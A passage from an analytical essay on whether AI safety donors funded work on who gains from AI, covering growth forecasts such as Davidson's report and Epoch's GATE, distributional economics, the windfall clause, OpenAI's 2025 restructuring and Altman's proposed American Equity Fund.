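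Manifund's experts gave away roughly $2 million between spring 2025 and summer 2026. A quarter of it went to the three Manifund projects, and Forethought received more than any other project. Many of these experts are alignment researchers, and one of them, Ethan Perez, wrote that Forethought had strongly influenced his safety research. People in the field therefore don't seem hostile to questions about power, although most of the field's money goes elsewhere.

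EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of effective altruist donors, has started a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million. Its main focus is technical safety and governance, including "post-AGI governance", or how society should run itself once AI can do most human work. The announcement doesn't list democracy as a priority, but someone studying how voters could keep their influence would have a reasonable chance of a grant.

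### Protecting democracy and extending it

Research on coups and disempowerment is, in an important sense, work on democracy, since a law on AI does little if someone overthrows the legislature that passed it. But most of the research is about protecting powers voters already have. A country could avoid every kind of coup and still let a few companies decide what AI to build, whose jobs it replaces and who owns it.

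The research on coups is weak evidence against the win-win argument, because a donor who isn't planning a coup gives up nothing by helping to prevent one. *Gradual Disempowerment* is stronger evidence, because if ordinary people need economic power to keep political power, even a safety donor who cares only about catastrophe has reason to fund unions and shared ownership. Forethought's researchers also treat growing economic inequality as a possible route to extreme concentration of power. So far, donors have mainly funded work that describes the problem.

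The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is the hardest case for the critics to explain. Its proposed ban could end only with both scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in", so the public could keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied. Few demands would cost AI companies more, and Tallinn would share the loss if he still holds his Anthropic stake.

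The statement doesn't define buy-in, however, and where buy-in falls on Arnstein's ladder depends on the definition. If a law required a referendum, voters would control one enormous decision. If it required a vote in Congress, their representatives would control it. If officials could infer buy-in from opinion polls, the public would only be consulted, and a company could try to sway the results with advertising. The system would also affect billions of people who can't vote in the country that builds it.

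A public veto would still be narrow, because voters could stop or allow superintelligence but the statement gives them no say over who would own it. The statement also doesn't cover the less powerful AI that employers already use.

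## Economics research: forecasting growth and asking who gains

Donors who worry about AI have also funded a good deal of economics research. One version of the allocation claim is that they paid economists to forecast how fast AI will make the economy grow and left others to ask who will gain. This fairly describes the two growth projects below, but people in the same network produced some of the leading work on distribution.

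### What a growth forecast leaves out

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year and pays 60 percent of it to workers. AI then doubles output, but machines do most of the work and the workers' share falls to 20 percent.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Labor's share | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Wages | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 | +300% |

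Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 over ten years, and labor's share starts at 60 percent. The growth forecast would be 7.2 percent a year whether or not labor kept that share. If it did, total wages would double from 60 to 120, but wages would rise at all only if labor's share stayed above 30 percent.

In the same example, a transfer of 20 units, one-eighth of capital income, would bring workers' income back to 60. Restoring their old share of total income would take 80 units, half of capital income. Ownership matters just as much. If workers owned half of the capital throughout, their total income would rise from 80 to 120 even though their wages fell.

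### Davidson's report on explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. At that rate the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

Tom Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know for its own planning whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2100 at about 80 percent. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, so if economics could rule out such growth, it would also rule out her forecast. Her definition covers only total output, which means that AI that impoverished most workers would not count as transformative unless output also grew that fast.

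#### The feedback loop

Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Growth in world output, however, has sped up over the past 10,000 years. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

Davidson explains past growth as a loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in developed countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth leveled off. AI that can replace human workers would restore the loop, because output could pay for more AI systems, which would do more research.

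The simplest mathematical version has a single input, capital:

output = capital^α

yearly addition to capital = *s* × output

Here *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, so capital grows at the rate *s* × capital^(α − 1). If α is 0.4, each doubling of capital cuts its growth rate by about a third, as when a company keeps buying laptops for the same number of employees. If α is 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15 percent, so growth accelerates.

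Ideas can push α above 1, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of factories and workers would raise output from 100 to 200, or to 400 if better technology also made each factory twice as productive. Today, investment can buy factories and research but not more people. Once AI can do people's jobs, AI labor adds to human labor, so investment can increase every important input.

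In this mechanism, as capital replaces labor, a larger share of output goes to the owners of capital, which makes reinvestment a stronger source of growth. Davidson uses labor's falling share to explain faster growth, but his headline result is still a probability about total output.

#### The odds and the objections

Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Multiplying these gives a chance of explosive growth of more than 10 percent, though elsewhere in the report he puts it at about 30 percent. He made these estimates before ChatGPT was released, and his estimate for the arrival of advanced AI now looks much too low, given that employees of frontier AI companies warned in 2026 that automated AI research may be close.

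Economists surveyed about growth to 2100 were far more skeptical. On average, they forecast growth of 2.1 percent a year per person, and each saw a 90 percent chance that growth would average below 5 percent. Davidson replies that the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and did not mention advanced AI.

The economist William Nordhaus checked American data up to 2014 for early signs of an acceleration in growth. Five of his seven tests showed no movement toward explosive growth, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt an explosion within about 20 years, but noted that national statistics can lag decades behind a new technology.

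Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the theory. Davidson's example is a cheese sandwich. If machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to put them together, sandwich production can go no faster than that person. Similarly, one essential task that is hard to automate could hold back the whole economy. Davidson answered that people would have a huge incentive to automate the last tasks or reorganize work to avoid them. Regulation, physical experiments and slow human adjustment could also slow growth, but he gave less than even odds that any such limit would prevent 30 percent growth.

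If machines can't do an essential task, employers have to pay people to do it, and those people's wages may become very high. Such bottlenecks therefore make both explosive growth and collapsing wages less likely. An economist who studies one of these outcomes has already done much of the work needed to study the other.

### GATE and its single household

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), built at Epoch AI, turns a similar loop into a simulation that anyone can run online. The acknowledgments list no funder for the model, but Coefficient is a major funder of Epoch.

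In the simulation, investment buys computer chips and pays for research that makes chips and software more efficient. The research equation has this form:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. More spending speeds up progress, but a positive φ means that each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Some of the resulting computing power trains AI to do a wider range of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do. Production then follows a fairly standard formula:

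output = *A* × *T*^(1 − α − μ) × *K*^α × *F*^μ

*K* is capital, *F* is something in fixed supply such as land, and *A* is all other technology, which stays constant. *T* combines the work done on every task. Labor on a task is the sum of human and digital workers if AI can do the task, and only human workers if it can't.

The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The model allows a substitution parameter of −1, for example. With that setting, if AI does a hundred times as much work as before on half of the tasks, *T* rises from 1 to only 1.98 if the displaced workers stay idle, and to 3.9 if they all move to the other half. If AI does a hundred times as much work on every task, *T* rises to 100. Most of the growth therefore comes near the end of automation.

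#### What GATE forecasts

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post introducing the model, projected annual growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent during automation, or roughly 6 to 60 percent. Investment in computing could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world could build enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades.

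With its default settings, the model forecast 23 percent world growth in 2027, a figure singled out by the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch itself called it unrealistic that the model immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, and advised people to read the results as a description of how growth might work rather than as precise predictions. The model assumes that AI can eventually do every task, including physical ones without robots, and it ignores shortages of training data. But it also leaves out progress in all other technologies, which would make growth faster.

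#### Why GATE can't show who gains

In the simulation, an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the lifetime welfare of one representative household. There are no competing companies and no workers bargaining with employers. Because there is only one household, the simulation cannot show some people being richer than others.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their version cannot model wages, prices or interest rates. They cite a "relatively limited interest in labor markets" as part of the reason for simplifying how they treat jobs. In the example of the doubling economy, GATE could show that output had reached 200, but not whether workers received 40 or 120. A user can tax computer hardware to see how much automation slows, but can't give the revenue to people who lost their jobs, because the model doesn't represent them.

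The omission affects the policy advice one might draw from the results. *AI and explosive growth redux*, a later Epoch AI post by the modelers, suggests that the world may be underinvesting in AI. Their simulations put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centers. That level is best for a household that automatically receives the gains, but a worker who owns no shares might reasonably prefer much less. Erdil and colleagues do put a version of the model with markets and wages first on their list of future work.

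### Economists who asked who gains

Some economists started with distribution. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe two ways machines that replace workers increase inequality. Innovators collect large profits, and the machines change the value of labor and capital, so wages fall while other incomes rise.

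Korinek and Stiglitz also ask when everyone could end up better off. In the doubling economy, owners of capital gain 120 units and workers lose 20, so the owners could compensate the workers and still keep 100. Taxes that discourage investment would reduce that surplus. But part of the owners' gain is a windfall, and Korinek and Stiglitz argue that under plausible conditions governments can tax enough of it to compensate the losers without much harm to growth. Whether governments would do so is a political matter, and the critics complain that donors paid little attention to it.

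Korinek and Megan Juelfs went further in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), which considers an economy where most labor has lost its value. They conclude that society should phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Many welfare systems instead push those people to work. Without wages, people would need income from widely shared capital or public benefits. Korinek and Juelfs would still encourage some work if it gives people social ties or keeps politics stable.

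Philip Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, covers both growth and labor's share. In most of the models they review, AI that lets capital replace labor speeds up growth and lowers labor's share. Wages can still rise when labor's share falls. If output in the example had grown to 400 instead of 200, workers' 20 percent share would have been 80, more than they earned before AI.

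#### Who paid for this work

Korinek and Stiglitz wrote their paper for a 2017 Toronto conference on the economics of AI. The Sloan Foundation, which is not one of the AI safety donors, then gave $914,250 for three more of these annual conferences. Trammell and Korinek's survey came from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. Korinek has also led work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee, but that doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for his paper with Juelfs.

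The people who forecast growth and the people who study distribution also knew each other. Korinek and Trammell both reviewed Davidson's drafts, and Korinek gave feedback on GATE. Donors and their staff knew about the distributional research, so ignorance can't explain why they didn't fund more of it.

### The dispute over "Capital in the 22nd Century"

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In the past, capital needed workers. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. Rich people who kept saving therefore lowered their own returns and raised other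 people's wages. This would no longer happen if machines could work without people.

In a fully automated economy, differences in saving could quickly make wealth diverge. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 10 percent a year on it. One reinvests six-tenths of that income and the other one-tenth, so their wealth grows by 6 and 1 percent a year. After 50 years the first family is about 11 times as rich as the second. Today the second family could still live on its wages, but under full automation it would have no wages.

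In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell adds that returns available only to private investors are already concentrating wealth, and that inheritance would matter far more after automation. He also warns that poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones.

#### What the critics dispute

The economist Brian Albrecht replied within two weeks in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He took up two of the essay's claims: that labor's share of income will fall to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is then "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Albrecht complained that the debate kept mixing up several separate issues. Each of them can change the conclusion:

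- **How easily machines replace workers.** If people remain essential for even a few tasks, or customers simply prefer a human, labor's share may stay well above zero.
- **How fast equipment wears out.** Suppose the owners in the doubling economy spend 60 of their 160 units replacing old chips. They keep only 100, and workers receive 29 percent of what is left to spend rather than 20 percent.
- **Differences in returns.** If ordinary savers can buy the same investments as billionaires, one of the two causes of growing inequality disappears, though differences in saving remain.
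- **Who really pays a tax on capital.** Today such a tax can reduce investment and leave workers with fewer tools and lower wages. After full automation there would be hardly any wages left to reduce.
- **International coordination.** If one country refuses to tax capital, owners can move their data centers there.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the related complaint in *Dos Capital* that people on all sides of these debates tend to leave their key assumptions unstated. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* presents a model that supports Trammell and Patel's focus on capital, but shared ownership also reduces inequality in the model, so a tax isn't the only remedy.

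The timing of Albrecht's last two issues matters for policy. A capital tax harms workers least after automation, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that voters may have lost the power to pass one by then. Giving people shares in advance avoids some of this problem, provided they can't sell the shares cheaply before they become valuable.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced the essay by saying "it's weird how little thought has gone into what to do about it". His remark supports the critics because he is so close to the AI safety field. It is a little unfair to Korinek, Stiglitz and Juelfs, who had published remedies years earlier, but few people had built on their work by designing a tax or an ownership scheme for an economy without wages.

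### Counting the economics grants

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants are the earliest test of this charge. According to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Musk provided most of the money, and Open Philanthropy provided $1,186,000, about a sixth.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes 34 of the projects. Two are about work or redistribution. Two more apply economics to other problems, one to trading software that could set off a financial crisis and the other to rules for AI systems that deal with one another. None involves forecasting economic growth.

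The larger of the two grants on distribution went to Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Michael Webb* that Webb wanted to find the best taxes and subsidies for the transition to a fully automated economy. High taxes could discourage the effort behind technological progress, while more automation could leave most people unemployed and in need of support. Webb was therefore studying growth and distribution together. The other grant paid for Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a one-day summit in Washington proposed by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi.

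The two grants total $145,318, about 2 percent of the $7 million. One research center under Nick Bostrom got $1.5 million. So in 2015 donors gave more to research on distribution than to growth forecasts, but very little to either.

Later records are too vague for a full count, because grants seldom come with a description of the economics they pay for. The grants and calls that can be sorted look like this:

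| Money | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Webb, 2015 | $76,318 | Both |
| Vardi, 2015 | $69,000 | Distribution, through jobs |
| MIT, "AI Trends and Impacts", around early 2025 | $3.6m | Unclear |
| Epoch AI, over three years | Part of $68m | Growth in GATE; future work may cover both |
| Coefficient's call on health and economic outcomes, 2026 | $10m to $30m | Both |

If Epoch spends even a tenth of its grant on economics, that will be $6.8 million, or 47 times the two 2015 grants combined. Growth forecasting may therefore have become the larger subject, depending on how Epoch spends the money. Coefficient's call for proposals is the main counterexample, but its effect on the balance depends on which proposals win.

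In another call, Open Philanthropy listed the economics of AI among the fields where it wanted to train and connect people. Its examples included a conference for economists on transformative AI and a workshop on governing explosive growth. None of the examples mentions inequality, though both events could cover it.

### Why donors paid for growth forecasts

One reason, which Davidson states outright, is that Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon transformative AI might arrive so that it could decide how to divide its money among causes. A growth forecast helps with that decision much more than a study of wages does. This explains the 2021 report well but GATE less well, because GATE's makers also offer the model to policymakers, who need to know what happens to workers.

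Donors could also say that plenty of economists were already studying distribution. In 2017 the Sloan Foundation gave Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo $502,129 to study how robots affect jobs, wages and productivity. With the money for the conferences, that comes to $1.4 million, nearly ten times the total of the Future of Life Institute's two grants. More money has arrived since, including a $200 million research fund from Anthropic.

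But growth theory had plenty of economists too. Davidson applied their models to AI that can do every job, a possibility most of them considered too unlikely to study. Research on distribution had the same gap. Economists had studied workers displaced by robots or trade agreements, but had much less often studied a world in which hardly anyone earns a wage. A funder who took that world seriously and looked for neglected work had as much reason to fund research on how to tax such an economy as on how fast it would grow.

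If the win-win argument is right, donors should avoid research that might recommend taxing them, and owners of technology shares would certainly prefer to read a forecast of enormous growth. Yet donors paid for Webb's 2015 project, which was explicitly about taxes and redistribution. Forethought, which has money from AI safety funders, gave Trammell a platform after he had called for a global tax on capital. These cases rule out only a complete refusal to fund the subject, since a research paper doesn't itself raise donors' taxes and so costs them very little.

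GATE's planner maximizes only the value of consumption, so the model leaves out the risk of an AI catastrophe as well as inequality. Epoch's funders care intensely about that risk and had no motive to hide it. The modelers seem to have left out whatever made the simulation hard to solve, and adding a second household with different wealth would have made it harder. Self-interest is therefore a poor explanation for the omission of inequality, though donors still chose to pay for a tool that could forecast growth but not who gains from it.

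## The windfall clause and OpenAI's capped profit

Korinek and Stiglitz left it to governments to tax AI's winners and compensate the losers. People in AI safety have designed ways to share extreme profits without waiting for a government. In a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. OpenAI adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019, which limited what investors could earn and assigned any excess to a nonprofit. No company has publicly signed a windfall clause, and OpenAI removed its caps in 2025.

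### The windfall clause

Nick Bostrom first proposed a windfall clause in *Superintelligence*, according to the effective altruism wiki entry *Windfall Clause*. Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's Oxford institute, worked out the details in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). The paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the European Research Council and OpenAI.

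*The Windfall Clause* aims to prepare for a future in which AI does most work and a few companies collect most of the income. It considers this unlikely but possible, and warns that such concentrated wealth could give a few shareholders too much political power.

#### What a company would owe

The payment depends on a company's pretax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above 1 percent of that total as a windfall. They chose a percentage because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

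The clause works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The rates below are the report's illustration, applied to its example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268bn | $0 |
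| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412bn | $24bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320bn | $464bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion for the year, a little under 10 percent of its profits.

Below the windfall threshold, the rates are very low. If the world economy produced $100 trillion, a company that earned $1 trillion would give away $9 billion, or 0.9 percent. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. The small early payments are mainly meant to establish the habit of paying and to make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

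The brackets also collect much more from one giant company than from several large ones with the same total profits. In the same $100 trillion economy, a single company with profits of $9 trillion would owe about $1.6 trillion, while ten companies that earned $900 billion each would owe $80 billion in total. Businesses that get rich by using AI rather than building it might never sign.

#### How the promise would bind

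The company would sign a contract with a "distributor", an organization that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. If the company refused to pay, the distributor could sue. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce the contract even if the distributor had promised nothing in return, because courts have traditionally favored pledges to charity.

*The Windfall Clause* also tries to close the obvious loopholes. The clause would count the profits of subsidiaries, and if a company sold its AI to a competitor that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit too. The paper admits that other loopholes probably remain, and that a company this powerful might bribe or threaten officials. It suggests, among other things, giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

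Shareholders might sue as well, since directors can't give a company's money away for no reason. The report argues that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that obligation costs about $649 million today, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. In exchange, the company gets goodwill, easier recruitment and less political risk.

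This argument weakens as the company gets closer to success. With a 10 percent chance of success and payments starting in ten years, the same method gives a cost of about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues saw the problem, called the project time-sensitive, and conceded that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. The clause is therefore easiest to sign when nobody expects to pay. Companies that might owe something had good reason to sign in 2020 and have less reason now.

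### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit but decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) promised that investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and that the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

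TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment with returns capped at $1 billion. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. If it returned $900 million, the nonprofit would get nothing.

The hundredfold cap required little sacrifice from investors, but it was far stricter on extreme profits than the windfall clause. It took all of the excess, while the clause's top rate is 50 percent. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. Board members with a financial stake could not vote on payouts. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, sat on the nonprofit's board, so one of the field's main donors had a representative there.

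OpenAI never had a single cap. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft was not part of the first round. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently for new investors. It also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years. If the reports were right, OpenAI had weakened the promise before it restructured.

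### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The final deal closed in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as shareholders'.

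OpenAI removed the caps, and its *Our structure* explains that everyone now holds ordinary stock, whose value can rise without limit. The foundation got 26 percent of the company, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft got roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion for the foundation to receive those shares, if the number of shares stayed the same.

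#### The foundation's claim on very large profits

OpenAI hasn't published the total of the old caps, so an exact comparison is impossible. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they entitled investors and employees to $500 billion altogether. The nonprofit's share would have changed like this:

| Total returns to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26%, without the warrant |
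|---|---|---|
| $300bn | $0 | $78bn |
| $1tn | $500bn | $260bn |
| $5tn | $4.5tn | $1.3tn |
| $10tn | $9.5tn | $2.6tn |

With these numbers, the nonprofit does better under the new terms if total returns stay below about $676 billion, and worse if they go above that. If the caps had totaled $2 trillion, the threshold would be $2.7 trillion. Either way, the nonprofit loses in the extreme outcomes that were the reason for having a cap.

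The warrant offsets some of the loss, but OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant". To match the old terms in the $5 trillion row, the foundation would need to own 90 percent of the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The filing values the foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion.

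Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit used to hold most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He concedes that the plan OpenAI abandoned would have been much worse. OpenAI argues that the nonprofit gets its money sooner. Taylor (2025), the board chair, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives."

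The tax filing supports Taylor on timing, because the nonprofit had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. A quarter of a valuable company may be worth more than nearly all of some enormous profits that never materialize. But OpenAI's mission is to build AI that outperforms people at most work, and success would make such profits much more plausible. The exchange therefore looks worse for the nonprofit the more likely OpenAI seems to succeed.

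#### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, hired a financial adviser and reviewed the proposal for more than a year. Her main conditions concern control and safety:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
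- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

The California Attorney General (2025) obtained similar terms, plus 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. His agreement relies on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit. Neither set of conditions limits investors' profits, sets a minimum stake for the foundation or reserves any of its money for people who lose work to AI.

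Some critics doubt that the nonprofit really controls the business. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", since he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, so the episode does little to support OpenAI's case. At the time of the deal, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though another director was due to leave the company's board within a year.

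Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warn that the foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the company's board, because it controls the company through a separate, special class of stock. After such a sale, it would have no share in later growth. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, which asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose such risks before it sells shares to the public. They also report that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

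### Objections to both schemes

Workers can lose their jobs long before any AI company earns 1 percent of gross world product or pays its investors 100 times their investment. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the clause is for one unlikely scenario and that other measures should cover other scenarios. The objection no longer applies to OpenAI in the same way, since the foundation already has assets it could sell. But to get those assets, the foundation gave up most of its claim on the extreme profits that such schemes are meant to share.

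Another problem is who chooses the recipients. The OpenAI Foundation's directors decide where its money goes, and they started with health and technical protection against AI's risks. Reich worries about this kind of unaccountable power, which the directors hold at the scale of the country's largest charity. O'Keefe and colleagues addressed the problem by sketching three alternatives: a fund run by experts, a trust that belongs equally to every living person, and a fund that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. They also suggested popular elections for some of the people in charge. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a later project to set up such a trust, which would pay a basic income to the poorest people first.

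A trust that paid everyone equally would leave its directors little to decide. Yet O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that a basic income should be the whole plan, because some health programs do more good per dollar. To win companies' support, they also considered giving them some influence over the spending.

Even with the best distributor, the windfall clause would hand out only money. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists wider sharing of profits as one meaning of "democratizing" AI, but a company can share its profits without letting the public decide anything about its products. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause leaves advanced AI under private control, and they leave the question of control to others.

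#### Can the company rewrite the promise?

OpenAI's profit caps are the best evidence that a company can later change its commitment to share excess profits. In 2019 OpenAI said that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", and in 2025 it changed the terms. The excess profits were due to OpenAI's own nonprofit, whose board approved the new terms unanimously, so the company didn't have to break a contract with an outsider.

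A windfall clause could be more durable if the distributor were independent of the company and had its own reasons to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose giving outside monitors a contractual right to sue a distributor's managers if they neglect its purpose. But a distributor can agree to new terms too, and even honest managers might accept a large settlement now rather than spend years in litigation against the world's richest company.

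#### Does a pledge displace taxation?

O'Keefe and colleagues themselves supply the evidence for this objection. They say one benefit to companies is that governments may be less inclined to tax or expropriate a business that has promised to share its windfall. They also describe American rules that let a company deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income, so some of the money would come out of public revenue.

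They nonetheless deny that the clause is a substitute for taxes. A private contract can't stop a legislature from taxing anyone, and they suggest that an independent body could release a company from its pledge once a well-designed, broadly legitimate tax had replaced it. They also give two reasons for having a pledge anyway:

- **A pledge can come before a law.** Few legislatures will bother to tax profits that nobody has earned yet. By the time the profits exist, their owner may be rich enough to defeat the tax.
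- **A pledge can work across borders.** A tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. If American AI replaces call-center workers in the Philippines, they have no claim on American tax revenue, but a contract could send them money.

The first reason depends on companies signing early, and none has signed. The second is more convincing, because no government can levy a tax on behalf of the whole world.

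### Whether the schemes answer the charge

The windfall clause disproves the claim that AI safety donors and researchers ignored distribution. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute helped fund a plan that could move hundreds of billions of dollars a year from shareholders to the rest of the world if it ever took effect.

The plan also fits the win-win argument closely. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to sign only if signing was largely in their own interest, and much of their legal case rests on how little the promise was likely to cost. They started there because they judged global taxation of AI profits politically infeasible, and they said plainly that they supported public solutions. A donor's wish to avoid taxes isn't needed to explain any of this. But a scheme that needs the consent of the people who would pay can't replace a tax, and no company has signed in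 six years, which suggests that companies don't consent even when the expected cost is low.

OpenAI's cap is a harder case for the critics, because it would have cost investors a lot of money in the situation it was meant for. The promise came from a company rather than a donor, and it lasted until OpenAI wanted a structure better suited to raising capital. Labor groups and AI safety commentators such as Mowshowitz both objected to what the nonprofit gave up, so they were on the same side about who gets the money. Neither could block the deal, but two elected attorneys general had real leverage over it, which they used mostly to secure the nonprofit's control and its power over safety.

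## Company and founder proposals for sharing AI gains

AI companies and their founders have offered tax plans, research grants, free shares and a national wealth fund to the public. Nearly all the money comes from the companies or the founders' own fortunes, so these plans are better evidence about the win-win critique of technology elites than about the donors who built AI safety. The two groups overlap at Anthropic. Olson (2026) points out in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism.

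### Altman's tax on companies and land

In March 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to make most goods cheap and to move income from workers to the owners of companies and land. He therefore wanted to tax those two things and put the proceeds into an American Equity Fund:

- Companies above a certain valuation would give the fund 2.5 percent of their market value every year, in shares.
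- Landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land every year, in cash.
- Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payment of cash and shares.

American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double within a decade, to a combined $160 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He put the payment at $13,500 because the tax would lower the value of shares and land.

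The plan would slowly change who owns American business. A founder who never sold a share would own about 22 percent less of the company after ten years, and half as much after 27 years. Altman held no OpenAI stock at the time, but he had a fortune in start-up investments, so he was proposing to tax people like himself. Giridharadas's win-win condition rules out this sort of proposal.

Altman, who was warier of voters, suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax so that people couldn't keep voting themselves more money. The public would gain a growing share of companies but lose some of its power to set the size of that share.

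He has since moved toward "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. This would work much like a dividend if people could sell their allotment, but would otherwise be closer to a voucher for the industry's own product.

### The OpenResearch cash study

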